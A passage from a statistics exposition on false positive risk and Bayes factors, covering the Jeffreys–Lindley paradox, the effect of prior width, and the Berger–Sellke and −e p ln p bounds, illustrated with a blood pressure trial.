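Larger samples can widen the disagreement. Benjamin and colleagues recommend increasing sample sizes by about 70 per cent to keep the power at 80 per cent under the stricter threshold. By the large-sample formula, with a prior probability of 0.1, this increase lowers the FPR for all results below 0.005 from 8 to 5 per cent but raises the FPR for a result of exactly 0.005 from 26 to 33 per cent.

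### A rule's record and a single result

P-less-than is the right calculation for anyone choosing a rule before the data exist. A journal might want to know how many of the significant findings it publishes will be false, or a funder whether a significant result from a proposed trial would be worth having. Neither has an observed p-value to use yet. For this reason, Bayarri and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of power to threshold with the design of an experiment, and the Bayes factor with its results.

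The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium used both approaches in 2007, when it searched the genome for variants linked to disease. It assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 for any one association and a power of 0.5, so it needed a threshold of 0.0000005 to get odds of 10 to 1 that a significant association was real. The consortium reported 21 associations, and other researchers have replicated virtually all of them. But it also calculated the odds for each association from that association's data, and these ranged from 10 to 1 against to overwhelmingly in favour. Quoting 10 to 1 for all 21 would have hidden which ones most needed checking.

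An HIV vaccine trial in Thailand shows how much the evidence can change when the calculation uses the exact result instead of only whether it fell below the threshold. Among about 8,200 people in each group, 74 became infected on placebo and 51 on the vaccine, giving z = 2.06. The planned one-sided test at the 0.05 level had a power of 0.45, so a significant result was nine times more probable if the vaccine worked than if it did not. Using a range of effects based on the trial team's planning, Bayarri and colleagues find that the actual result was only four times more probable. With even prior odds, this raises the FPR from 10 to 20 per cent. No alternative could raise the Bayes factor for z = 2.06 to nine, whereas z = 3 would have given 35.

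Some statisticians would object that error rates describe procedures, and that a probability for a single result is not a frequentist quantity. Bayarri and colleagues reply that reporting the Bayes factor also has a long-run guarantee. When the null is true, the Bayes factors reported for significant results average out to power divided by the threshold, so the reports are accurate on average by the frequentist standard. Always reporting that ratio, such as 9 to 1, would also meet the standard, but it would treat z = 1.7 and z = 5 as equally strong evidence.

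Replication results also suggest that pooling all significant results discards useful information. Benjamin and colleagues cite a psychology project in which 50 per cent of findings with an original p below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85 and 44 per cent, although from only 16 studies. A reader who knew only that p was below 0.05 could not have told the two groups apart, though a failed replication does not prove that the original finding was a false positive.

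For a single result with a known p-value, p-equals is the better method, but its answer depends much more on the alternative. As power rises from 80 to 99.9 per cent, the p-less-than FPR stays at about 5 or 6 per cent, while the p-equals FPR rises from 29 to 97 per cent. A researcher who uses the exact p-value therefore needs to specify more carefully which effect sizes are plausible.

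## Why does a spread-out alternative make the null look better?

A researcher who names a single effect size can reach a badly mistaken conclusion if the true effect is some other size. Allowing for a range of sizes avoids that mistake, but the Bayes factor against the null then averages the likelihoods of all those sizes, and the ones that fit the data badly lower it.

Suppose a researcher believes that the blood pressure drug, if it works, lowers pressure by 3, 6 or 9 mmHg, with equal probability. The observed fall of 3.92 mmHg, with a standard error of 2 mmHg, is 6.1 times as probable under a true fall of 3 mmHg as under the null, 4.0 times as probable under 6 mmHg, and 0.27 times as probable under 9 mmHg. These ratios average 3.5, which gives an FPR of 22 per cent.

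A more cautious colleague allows ten sizes, from 3 to 30 mmHg in steps of 3. The seven extra sizes are so far from the observed fall that they add almost nothing to the total (the ratio for 12 mmHg is 0.002), but the colleague divides that total by ten instead of three. The Bayes factor drops to 1.04 and the FPR rises to 49 per cent. Extending the list to 60 mmHg raises the FPR to 66 per cent. All these researchers have the same data and give the drug the same chance of working, but the colleague with ten sizes has put 70 per cent of the alternative's probability on effects that the trial almost rules out.

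### The Bayes factor for a bell-shaped alternative

The spread-out alternative is often a normal curve centred on zero, which makes small effects more probable than large ones and harm as probable as benefit. Let r be the curve's standard deviation divided by the standard error of the estimate. In the blood pressure trial, the standard error is 2 mmHg, so a curve with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg has r = 6/2 = 3.

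Under this alternative, the observed z is the sum of two independent parts. One is the true effect, which has a standard deviation of r, and the other is chance error, which has a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so z follows a normal curve centred on zero with variance 1 + r². The height of that curve at the observed z is proportional to

(1 + r²)^(−1/2) exp[−z² / (2(1 + r²))]

The height of the null curve is proportional to exp(−z²/2), with the same constant. Dividing the first by the second gives

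BF = (1 + r²)^(−1/2) exp[z²r² / (2(1 + r²))]

The table applies this formula to z = 1.96.

| r | Standard deviation of effects in the blood pressure trial | Bayes factor | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mmHg | 1.8 | 35% |
| 1.7 | 3.4 mmHg | 2.1 | 32% |
| 3 | 6 mmHg | 1.8 | 36% |
| 6.4 | 13 mmHg | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 mmHg | 0.67 | 60% |
| 31.6 | 63 mmHg | 0.22 | 82% |
| 100 | 200 mmHg | 0.07 | 94% |

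The exponential part of the formula grows with r, because a wider curve gives more probability to effects as large as the one observed. But it never exceeds exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 for z = 1.96. The other part, (1 + r²)^(−1/2), penalizes spread by shrinking as the curve widens, and is close to 1/r when r is large. In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins (2013) calls this part the Ockham factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

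A bell curve centred on zero gives the lowest FPR when 1 + r² = z². For p = 0.05, that means an r of about 1.7 and an FPR of 32 per cent, although priors of other shapes can go lower. If r is much smaller than 1.7, the alternative is hardly different from the null, and the FPR approaches 50 per cent.

These figures assume that the researcher did not predict the direction of the effect. Someone who was sure beforehand that the drug could only lower blood pressure would keep just that half of the curve and double its height. This nearly doubles the Bayes factor, so the FPR falls from 32 to 20 per cent at r = 1.7 and from 82 to 70 per cent at r = 31.6.

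### Why a "know-nothing" prior cannot be used

Someone with no idea how large the effect might be could try to express this with a prior that is flat over a very wide range. Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who developed this kind of Bayesian test in the 1930s, gave an approximate formula for a flat range. With the alternative on top, and the width of the range in standard errors, it is

BF = (2.5 / width) × exp(z²/2)

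where 2.5 is the square root of 2π. Roughly speaking, only about 2.5 standard errors' worth of the range contributes anything, and the rest is wasted. In the blood pressure trial, a flat prior from −20 to +20 mmHg is 20 standard errors wide and gives a Bayes factor of 0.86, or an FPR of 54 per cent. Doubling the range halves the Bayes factor and raises the FPR to 70 per cent.

Widening the range of the alternative favors the null without limit. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out that if the range is infinite, the null is certain to be favored whatever the data, a result he called a "silly answer". Even z = 5, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, would support the null if the prior were wide enough. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows that Jeffreys had seen the problem in 1935. Jeffreys wrote that with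 no information about the possible range, "we shall never be able to infer a systematic difference", no matter how many observations there are.

This surprises people who know Bayesian methods mainly from estimation, where a very wide prior usually does no harm. Doubling the width of a flat prior halves the probability it gives to every small interval of effect sizes. In estimation, this leaves the relative probabilities of those effect sizes unchanged. In a test with a lump prior, the null keeps its probability of 0.5 while every small interval of other effect sizes loses half of its probability.

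Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, sees nothing paradoxical in this. If a researcher is completely undecided about what the alternative means, the only definite information is that the effect could be zero, and there is no usable alternative to choose. Robert therefore supports the ban on infinitely wide priors in tests of a point null. Jeffreys gave a more practical reason for avoiding them, which is that a serious suggestion that an effect is zero already suggests the effect is fairly small.

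### Larger samples and the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Because r is the prior's standard deviation divided by the standard error, it grows when the prior gets wider or the standard error gets smaller. With 50 patients per group and a prior standard deviation of 6 mmHg, r is 3 and the FPR for p = 0.05 is 36 per cent. Widening the prior to 60 mmHg raises r to 30 and the FPR to 82 per cent. Keeping the prior at 6 mmHg but recruiting 5,000 patients per group cuts the standard error to 0.2 mmHg, which gives the same r and FPR.

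Berger and Sellke show the effect of sample size by setting the standard deviation of possible effects equal to that of a single observation. This makes r² equal to the number of observations. Their results, as percentages, are:

| Observations | FPR, p = 0.05 | FPR, p = 0.01 | FPR, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 21% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 37% | 14% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 42% | 16% | 2.6% |
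| 50 | 52% | 22% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 60% | 27% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 53% | 12.4% |

With 50 observations, p = 0.05 leaves the null slightly more probable than it was before the experiment, and with 1,000 observations, even p = 0.01 does.

This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For any p-value, however small, and any fixed prior of this kind, there is a sample size beyond which a result with that p-value supports the null. Lindley pointed out that a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the effect is not zero and still have 95 per cent belief that it is zero. According to Robert, both are true under Berger and Sellke's prior when z = 1.96 and there are 16,818 observations.

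Lindley used a flat prior but left its width out of the formula, a slip that Bartlett corrected. The published figures are still right if the prior's range is one unit wide and the standard deviation of an observation is also one unit. Lindley also mistakenly wrote that the 95 per cent point comes at about 10,000 observations, where his table gives only 85 per cent. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, calculates that reaching 95 per cent takes 105,685 observations.

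A significant result can be worthless as evidence even with a much smaller sample. Lindley's example is a telepathy experiment in which guessing succeeds one time in five. For someone who starts by giving telepathy a 50 per cent probability, a result of p = 0.05 after 48 trials leaves that probability unchanged.

Jeffreys argued that a real effect stays the same size as data accumulate while the standard error shrinks, so the estimate should end up many standard errors from zero. If it is still only about two standard errors away in a very large sample, the effect is either zero or tiny. A prior spread over a wide range gives little probability to an effect that tiny.

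Jeffreys and Lindley disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Jeffreys thought the two methods would give opposite answers only in "very rare" cases, whereas Lovric argues that such cases are routine now that genetics and social media research use millions of observations. Under the formula, both seem partly right. In Berger and Sellke's example with 1,000 observations, the methods conflict when p is between 0.0085 and 0.05. A true null gives such a result about 4 per cent of the time, and a real effect drawn from the prior does so less than 2 per cent of the time. These cases are rare among all tests, but they make up about four fifths of the significant results from true nulls.

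### Does it make sense to hold the p-value fixed?

Robert objects that the paradox keeps z fixed as the sample grows, which would not happen in an actual experiment. If the null is true, z varies at random. If there is a real effect, z grows without limit, as *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) also points out. Robert adds that in the long run, the p-value and the Bayes factor will both count against the null when the effect is real.

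That is correct, but the paradox also arises between a small trial and a large trial that both happened to give p = 0.05, so it does not need one experiment whose z stays at 1.96 as the sample grows. Readers of journals see such pairs of trials all the time. Lindley was writing about their situation when he concluded that "5% in to-day's small sample does not mean the same" as 5% in tomorrow's large one.

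The conflict also depends on using the same threshold for every sample size. The data favour neither hypothesis when the Bayes factor is 1. With Berger and Sellke's prior, this happens at z = 2.0 for 50 observations (p = 0.045), 2.6 for 1,000 (p = 0.0085) and 3.7 for a million (p = 0.0002). This break-even z grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) treats the paradox as a direct consequence of this logarithmic correction, not as a defect of either school of statistics.

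A frequentist can make much the same correction by lowering the significance threshold as the sample grows. Wagenmakers and Ly quote Egon Pearson saying in 1953 that this would be quite legitimate, because when a large sample gives more power than anyone needs, it makes sense to trade some of it for fewer false positives. Neyman and Pearson's theory can therefore largely avoid the paradox, which remains a problem for anyone who treats a given p-value as a fixed amount of evidence.

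Lovric insists on separating the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which comes from more data, from Bartlett's "silly answer", which comes from a vaguer prior. Robert notes that the two are mathematically equivalent, which follows because only r appears in the formula. The distinction still matters when looking for a remedy, because a researcher can avoid Bartlett's problem by choosing a sensible prior width, but any fixed width leads to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox if the sample is large enough.

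The effect also does not depend on the null being exactly zero. Cousins shows that it appears whenever the standard error is much larger than the effects allowed by the null and much smaller than those allowed by the alternative. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) finds the same distortion when the null covers a narrow interval around zero.

### How quickly the alternative loses support

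When p stays at 0.05, a larger sample reduces the evidence for a simple alternative far more than for a diffuse one. For a large sample, the Bayes factor of a diffuse alternative is close to exp(z²/2)/r. r grows as √n, where n is the sample size, so the Bayes factor falls as 1/√n, and quadrupling the sample halves it. For a simple alternative, the likelihood ratio is exp(zδ − δ²/2). Since δ also grows as √n, δ² grows in proportion to n and the ratio falls exponentially.

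The table compares an alternative of exactly 5.6 mmHg, with the direction named, and a bell curve whose standard deviation is 5.6 mmHg.

| Patients per group | Fall that gives p = 0.05 | FPR, exactly 5.6 mmHg | FPR, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.92 mmHg | 17% | 35% |
| 200 | 1.96 mmHg | 99.1% | 47% |
| 800 | 0.98 mmHg | Over 99.9% | 63% |

With 800 patients per group, the odds in favour of the null are less than 2 to 1 compared with the bell curve, but more than 10^17 to 1 compared with the simple alternative. The bell curve loses support slowly because it always gives some probability to small effects, which fit the data well as the observed fall shrinks.

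The statistician Jack Good used a simple alternative to explain the paradox to people who distrust Bayesian methods. In his example, a student names any bias that a coin might have, such as a 57 per cent chance of heads. If 16,700 tosses then give 8,517 heads, the p-value is just below 0.01, but the proportion of heads is 51 per cent, which is closer to 50 than to 57. Whatever bias the student names, a result with this p-value will be closer to 50 per cent than to that bias if the sample is large enough.

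Cousins would not call this case or Colquhoun's experiment with 64 people per group the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. In both, the alternative allows only one effect, which fits the data worse than zero does, so any comparison of likelihoods would favour the null. A diffuse alternative always includes the observed effect, which fits at least as well as zero, but the comparison can still favour the null.

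### One result that favours and disfavours the null

Take a blood pressure trial with 2,000 patients per group. The standard error is 0.32 mmHg, so a fall of 0.62 mmHg gives z = 1.96 and p = 0.05. If the alternative is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, r is 31.6. Two statements are then true of the same data:

- The result is 4.6 times more probable if the drug does nothing than if its effect comes from the bell curve.
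- The result is 6.8 times more probable if the drug lowers pressure by exactly 0.62 mmHg than if it does nothing.

These statements are consistent because they compare the null with different alternatives. The null fits the data worse than an effect of 0.62 mmHg does, but better than the effects under the bell curve do on average. Any true fall between zero and 1.24 mmHg, twice the observed fall, fits better than no effect. Only 5 per cent of the bell curve's probability is in this range. The other 95 per cent is on effects that fit worse than zero, mostly far worse. Multiplying 4.6 by 6.8 shows that an effect of exactly 0.62 mmHg fits about 32 times better than the bell curve as a whole.

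Smithson (2019), in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, calls such results "Lindley cases" and gives an example with 524 successes in 985 trials. Under the null, the success rate is 50 per cent, and under the alternative, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The data favour the null over this alternative by 3.3 to 1. Yet they favour every specific rate between about 51.0 and 55.3 per cent over the null by more than 3 to 1. Neither hypothesis predicts the data well, since the probability of exactly 524 successes is 0.0034 under the null and 0.0010 under the alternative. Smithson warns that a Bayes factor only compares the two hypotheses the researcher chose, and a third may predict the data much better than either.

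Smithson also calculates that when the null is true and there are 5,000 observations, about 13 per cent of experiments would favour the null over a diffuse alternative by at least 3 to 1 and favour some specific effect over the null by at least 3 to 1. Smithson concludes that Bayes factors cannot prove a point null.

However, the figure of 6.8 in the blood pressure trial is much less impressive than it looks, because some specific effect will nearly always fit the data better than zero. The observed effect always does, unless it is exactly zero. If researchers could choose the effect after seeing the data, no result could ever support the null. Even when the null is true, chance alone makes some effect beat it by 3 to 1 or more in about 14 per cent of experiments.

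If a theory had predicted a success rate of 53 per cent before Smithson's 985 trials took place, the data would favour that theory over the null by more than 7 to 1. The fact that the data also favour the null over a flat prior would not weaken that result. Whether the data support the null depends on which alternative someone had good reason to propose.

In the blood pressure trial, the dispute also matters less for the patients than it might seem from the odds. If the drug has an effect, it almost certainly changes blood pressure by less than about 1.3 mmHg, so a doctor who wants a fall of 5 mmHg can reject the drug without deciding between the null and the bell curve.

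### Can the choice of width reverse any significant result?

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that researchers can make any result significant at the 0.05 level count for either side by changing the width of a normal prior. The proof follows the Bayes factor as r increases from zero. At r = 0, the alternative is the same as the null and the Bayes factor is 1. Provided z is greater than 1, the Bayes factor first rises to a peak at r² = z² − 1, then falls towards zero. Somewhere beyond the peak it must pass through 1 again, and it does so only once. Lovric calls this the flip point, and it satisfies

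(1 + r²) ln(1 + r²) = z²r²

where ln is the natural logarithm. Any narrower prior favours the alternative and any wider one favours the null.

| z | p | r at the flip point | Same width in the trial with 50 patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 6.4 | 13 mmHg |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 23 | 45 mmHg |
| 3 | 0.003 | 90 | 180 mmHg |

In one of Lovric's examples, 50 observations give z = 2.0. Increasing the prior standard deviation of the effect from 0.8 to 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single observation raises the FPR from 45 to 60 per cent. With 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, increasing it from 0.05 to 2 raises the FPR from 38 to 95 per cent.

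The theorem is correct, but a wide enough prior can make the evidence for the null arbitrarily strong, whereas at p = 0.05 a narrow one can never raise the Bayes factor for the alternative above 2.1. "Opposite conclusions" therefore overstates the difference in Lovric's first example, since FPRs of 45 and 60 per cent both leave it unclear whether the null is true.

The theorem also applies to results that no believable prior could reverse. In the trial with 50 patients per group, reversing z = 3 would require effects with a standard deviation of more than 180 mmHg, which is absurd for blood pressure. The prior's width matters most for results near p = 0.05 and in very large samples, where the flip point can be a width that people might reasonably choose. With 5,000 patients per group, the flip point at z = 1.96 is only 1.3 mmHg, so two doctors who expected effects of about 1 mmHg and about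 5 mmHg would draw opposite conclusions.

The problem can be greater in other fields, such as particle physics. Cousins reports that in some searches there, the range of possible effects is so wide compared with the measurement error that the Ockham factor could reverse results with z up to at least 4. Reversing a result at z = 4 requires r to be about 3,000.

### Is the penalty for vagueness fair?

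Jeffreys defended the penalty as a correction for selection. The null specifies one value for the true effect, whereas a diffuse alternative allows many, and a researcher who picks the one that best fits the data should correct for having had so many to choose from. Suppose the true effect could be anywhere from −20 to +20 mmHg with equal probability, and the standard error is 0.32 mmHg. The estimate then has a 1.6 per cent chance of landing within one standard error of zero, compared with 68 per cent if the drug does nothing. If it does land there, Jeffreys's rule to "adopt the less remarkable coincidence" favours the null.

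Without this penalty, data could never favour the null, because some value allowed by the alternative would always fit at least as well. Even with the penalty, support for the null builds up slowly. Jeffreys calculated that if a coin could have any bias, seven heads in a row would give odds of at least 10 to 1 against fairness, but it would take 80 heads and 80 tails to reach 10 to 1 in favour.

The argument for a penalty is convincing, but it does not determine how wide the prior should be. The penalty is fair to a researcher who thought effects of 20 mmHg were plausible, because the data have refuted much of what that researcher believed, but it is unfair to one who expected about 2 mmHg and used a wide prior only because it was in a textbook or computer program. Berger and Sellke found the scale of their own prior "particularly troubling" and did not try to defend it. In the example with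 50 observations and z = 2.0, Lovric finds that the default prior in some widely used software, which has fatter tails than a normal curve, gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, so a slightly different default would have favored one hypothesis or the other.

Bartlett suggested making the prior narrower as the planned sample gets larger, because researchers often plan large samples when they expect a small effect. This keeps r constant, so the FPR for p = 0.05 no longer depends on the sample size. It is the equivalent, for a spread-out alternative, of Colquhoun's practice of holding power constant, and it has the same weakness, since a sample may be large for reasons unrelated to the expected effect. Wagenmakers and Ly raise this objection and add that if the alternative moves closer to zero with every increase in the sample, the null can never gain strong support, however much data agrees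 with it.

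## How low can the false positive risk go if the alternative is chosen to suit the data?

Nobody can prove which width is right, so one response is to choose the alternative that best suits the data. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, writing for psychologists, gave the null a probability of 0.5 and looked for the distribution of effect sizes that would make the result count most heavily against it. Nobody could honestly hold such a prior before the experiment, because it depends on the result. But it gives a floor for the FPR, because no prior that a researcher does hold can give a lower FPR than the most favourable prior of the same kind.

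Berger and Sellke worked out this floor in 1987 for four classes of alternative. In their reply to commentators, they agreed that the 1963 paper already contained the essence of their own, but they thought a new account worthwhile because very few of the people they talked to knew of the earlier results.

### Four classes of alternative

Because the Bayes factor is an average of likelihood ratios, it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the alternative can have any distribution at all, the best choice therefore puts all its probability on the effect that fits the data best, which is the observed effect. Setting δ equal to z in the formula exp(zδ − δ²/2) gives

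largest BF, any distribution = exp(z²/2)

In the trial with 50 patients per group, the alternative chosen to suit the data is that the drug lowers blood pressure by exactly 3.92 mmHg. The Bayes factor is then 6.8 and the false positive risk is 12.8 per cent.

That alternative gets the direction right as well as the size. Someone with no reason to expect a fall rather than a rise would use a distribution that is symmetric about zero. Any symmetric distribution is a mixture of pairs, such as a fall or rise of 2 mmHg and a fall or rise of 5 mmHg, so its Bayes factor is an average over pairs and cannot beat the best pair. For p-values of 0.1 or less, the best pair is almost exactly the observed effect and its mirror image. The half of the probability on a rise is almost entirely wasted, so

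largest BF, symmetric distribution ≈ ½ exp(z²/2)

This is 3.4 for p = 0.05, and the FPR is 22.7 per cent.

Two spikes are still a strange opinion about a drug. People who think that an effect of 4 mmHg is possible usually think that 2 mmHg is at least as likely. Berger and Sellke's third class therefore contains only symmetric distributions that never rise as one moves away from zero. Each of these is a stack of flat slabs of different widths, all centred on zero, so the best one is a single slab. If it runs from −K to +K standard errors, then

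BF = [Φ(K − z) − Φ(−K − z)] / [2K φ(z)]

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to the left of x. The best K has no simple formula, but a numerical search gives 2.78 for z = 1.96. In the blood pressure trial, this slab runs from −5.6 to +5.6 mmHg.

The fourth class consists of normal curves centred on zero. The Bayes factor peaks when r² = z² − 1, and putting this into the earlier formula gives

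largest BF, normal curve = exp(z²/2) / (z√e)

where e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. The second column below shows the most favourable alternative in the blood pressure trial when p = 0.05.

| Class | Most favourable alternative | Largest BF, p = 0.05 | Lowest FPR, p = 0.05 | Lowest FPR, p = 0.01 | Lowest FPR, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | A fall of exactly 3.92 mmHg | 6.83 | 12.8% | 3.5% | 0.44% |
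| Symmetric | A fall or rise of exactly 3.92 mmHg | 3.41 | 22.7% | 6.8% | 0.88% |
| Symmetric and single-peaked | Flat from −5.6 to +5.6 mmHg | 2.45 | 29.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Normal | Standard deviation of 3.4 mmHg | 2.11 | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.35% |

Of all possible alternatives, simple or diffuse, the most favourable is a simple one. Every diffuse alternative is less favourable because it puts some probability on effects that fit the data less well.

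Even the lowest of these floors is more than twice the p-value, and the proportional gap widens as the p-value falls. In the single-peaked class, the lowest FPR is about 6 times the p-value at p = 0.05, 11 times at 0.01 and 18 times at 0.001. According to Berger and Sellke, to bring the FPR for p = 0.05 down to 5 per cent with a symmetric alternative, a researcher would have to start out 85 per cent sure that the effect was real and also choose the most favourable pair of effects, which they call "blatant bias".

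If the observed effect is less than one standard error from zero (p above 0.32), no symmetric alternative fits the data better than the null. Any such result is evidence for the null, though possibly very weak.

The floor of 22.7 per cent can also hold when the null is that the drug changes blood pressure by less than some small amount in either direction, rather than by exactly zero. Berger and Sellke show that the floor for symmetric distributions stays the same as long as the observed effect is at least one standard error beyond the edge of the null range. In this trial, that allows a range of up to 1.9 mmHg. The floor does not change because it is calculated by placing the null's probability where in the range it fits the data worst, which is at zero.

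This result requires roughly normal errors. In an extreme case, a researcher has only two observations from which to estimate the standard deviation. The t distribution then has such fat tails that p = 0.05 requires an effect 12.7 standard errors from zero, and the floor for single-peaked alternatives is only 6.4 per cent. Berger and Sellke do not find this agreement with the p-value reassuring. With tails that fat, and any fixed prior, the FPR eventually moves back towards 50 per cent as the result becomes more extreme.

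### A bound calculated from the p-value alone

Sellke and colleagues found a shortcut that skips effect sizes altogether and works with the distribution of the p-value. Under the null, this distribution is flat with a height of 1. If there is a real effect, small p-values should be more common than large ones. A convenient family of curves with this property is

f(p) = ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1

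When ξ = 1, the curve is flat, as it is under the null, and smaller values of ξ put more of the p-values near zero.

The Bayes factor for an observed p is the height of this curve divided by 1. To find the value of ξ that makes it as large as possible, take the logarithm, ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p, and set its slope to zero:

1/ξ + ln p = 0, so ξ = −1/ln p

With this ξ, p^ξ equals 1/e whatever p is, and the height of the curve simplifies to

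largest BF = 1 / (−e p ln p)

For p = 0.05, ln p is −3.00, so the largest Bayes factor is 1/(2.718 × 0.05 × 3.00) = 2.46 and the lowest FPR is 1/3.46, or 29 per cent. The lowest FPR is 11 per cent for p = 0.01 and 1.8 per cent for p = 0.001. The formula applies only when p is below 1/e, or 0.37. For larger p-values, the flat curve in the family gives the largest Bayes factor, which is 1.

The area under the most favourable curve to the left of the observed p is p^ξ, which equals 1/e. Under that curve, 37 per cent of experiments on real effects therefore give a p-value at least as small as the one observed, whatever the observed value is.

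Real experiments need not produce p-values that follow these particular curves. Sellke and colleagues therefore prove the same bound for a much larger class. Its main requirement is that p-values under the alternative concentrate more and more towards zero. For example, the share of p-values below 0.01 that are also below 0.005 must be at least as large as the share of those below 0.1 that are also below 0.05. The bound is close to the results for normal data. At p = 0.05, the largest Bayes factor is 2.46 by the formula, 2.45 for single-peaked alternatives and 2.11 for normal curves. *On the Interpretation of P-Values* (Sellke, 2017) misprints the 2.11 as 2.01. At p = 0.01, the best flat slab gives 8.2, slightly above the formula's 8.0, so the bound is only approximate for single-peaked alternatives.

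Colquhoun is wrong to describe the formula as giving the largest odds against the null that any prior can produce, "whatever its shape". A single point at the observed effect gives higher odds, 6.8, and Sellke and colleagues note that symmetric pairs of points also fall outside the conditions for the bound. Colquhoun's figure of 27 per cent for one specific effect size is also below the 29 per cent that the formula gives as the minimum.

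Sellke also describes a realistic way for the bound to fail. Laboratories often run a full experiment only if a pilot study looks promising. The real effects that reach the full experiment may then cluster about two standard errors from zero rather than spread out from it. If they all lay between 1.5 and 2 standard errors, a one-sided p of 0.04 would have a Bayes factor of at least 4.5, but the formula's maximum is 2.9. Planning for a power of 80 per cent can cause similar clustering, since it puts the expected effect at 2.8 standard errors. The formula can also fail in very small samples. For a two-sided t-test and normal priors, Sellke finds that it holds at p = 0.05 with at least 10 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much data went into estimating the standard deviation), but needs at least 19 at p = 0.001.

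Sellke finds that the same formula can be used for one-sided tests, with the one-sided p-value in place of the two-sided one. In the blood pressure trial, the one-sided p-value is 0.025, so for a researcher who predicted a fall, the Bayes factor is at most 4.0 and the FPR is at least 20 per cent.

The largest possible Bayes factor for p = 0.05 is anywhere between about 2 and 7, so a reader has to choose which floor on the false positive risk to use. Sellke argues that significance testing puts the burden of proof on whoever rejects the null, so a researcher who wants to claim a Bayes factor above the formula's 2.46 should explain why real effects in that field would cluster near the observed one. This seems reasonable as a default, and researchers in a field with good pilot data could provide that explanation.

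### How often would the drugs be useless?

Many users of significance tests distrust priors, so Sellke and colleagues restated the argument as a simulation. Like Colquhoun's, it counts how many tests with p just under 0.05 come from useless drugs, but the user can give the working drugs any effects. If half the drugs are useless, they account for at least 23 per cent of those tests, whatever effects the user chooses. For p close to 0.01, the figure is at least 7 per cent.

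The reason is that p-values in a narrow band just under 0.05 are never very common. They are most frequent when power is about 50 per cent, and even then a working drug produces them less than four times as often as a useless one. If the true effect is four standard errors, a working drug produces them only about half as often as a useless one, because most of its p-values are much smaller.

The FPR falls to 23 per cent only if every working drug has a true effect of about two standard errors. Sellke and colleagues report that it is usually close to 50 per cent for p near 0.05 and close to 15 per cent for p near 0.01. These figures depend on which simulations one runs, and Sellke's later rule of thumb gives a lower one for p = 0.05. Under that rule, if the median p-value for real effects lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the Bayes factor is typically about three quarters of the bound. For p = 0.05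 the Bayes factor is then 1.8 and the FPR is 35 per cent. For p = 0.01 the FPR is 14 per cent, in line with the simulation.

### Goodman's bound and Johnson's tests

Steven Goodman, in a 1999 article for doctors, recommended reporting the largest Bayes factor that any alternative could give. This is exp(z²/2), the 1963 result for distributions of any kind, and it gives an FPR of 12.8 per cent for p = 0.05. Colquhoun's comparison of methods instead gives "Goodman's" figure as 22.7 per cent, because Colquhoun inserts a factor of 2, which turns the bound for any distribution into the bound for symmetric ones.

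Valen Johnson, a statistician, took a different route in 2013 with what are called uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests. The researcher first decides how large a Bayes factor would count as convincing, say γ. Johnson then chooses the alternative that gives the best chance of reaching γ, whatever the true effect is. For a one-sided test in a large sample, exp(zδ − δ²/2) exceeds γ when

z > (ln γ)/δ + δ/2

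The best δ is √(2 ln γ), which makes the right-hand side as small as possible. That minimum is also √(2 ln γ), so Johnson's alternative is a single effect size exactly at the significance threshold. For a one-sided threshold of 0.05, z is 1.645, so the alternative is 1.645 standard errors from zero (3.3 mmHg in the blood pressure trial) and γ is exp(1.645²/2) = 3.9. A result exactly at the threshold has an FPR of 20.5 per cent.

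According to Colquhoun, Johnson finds an FPR of 17 to 25 per cent for p = 0.05 across common tests, which corresponds to Bayes factors between 5 and 3. Johnson's alternative does not depend on the data, unlike the others in this section. But when a result only just reaches significance, the observed effect coincides with Johnson's alternative, so for p = 0.05 it gives the same answer as choosing the best-fitting alternative after seeing the data. The two differ for stronger results. At z = 3, Johnson's alternative gives a Bayes factor of 36, while a single point at the observed effect gives 90.

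### Do the methods really agree?

Colquhoun writes that many of the ways to calculate a Bayes factor agree "within a factor of 2 or so", and that three of them lead to much the same conclusions. If methods agreed this closely in general, the choice of alternative would hardly matter. The first three rows below show those three methods, and the last two use Berger and Sellke's figures for a bell curve of fixed width.

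| Alternative | How its position or width is set | FPR, p = 0.05 | FPR, p = 0.01 | FPR, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One effect size, 16 people per group | To give a power of 0.78 | 27% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Observed effect and its mirror image | By the data | 23% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| −e p ln p | By the data, within a class | 29% | 11% | 1.8% |
| Bell curve, r = 10 | Before the data | 60% | 27% | 4.5% |
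| Bell curve, r = 31.6 | Before the data | 82% | 53% | 12% |

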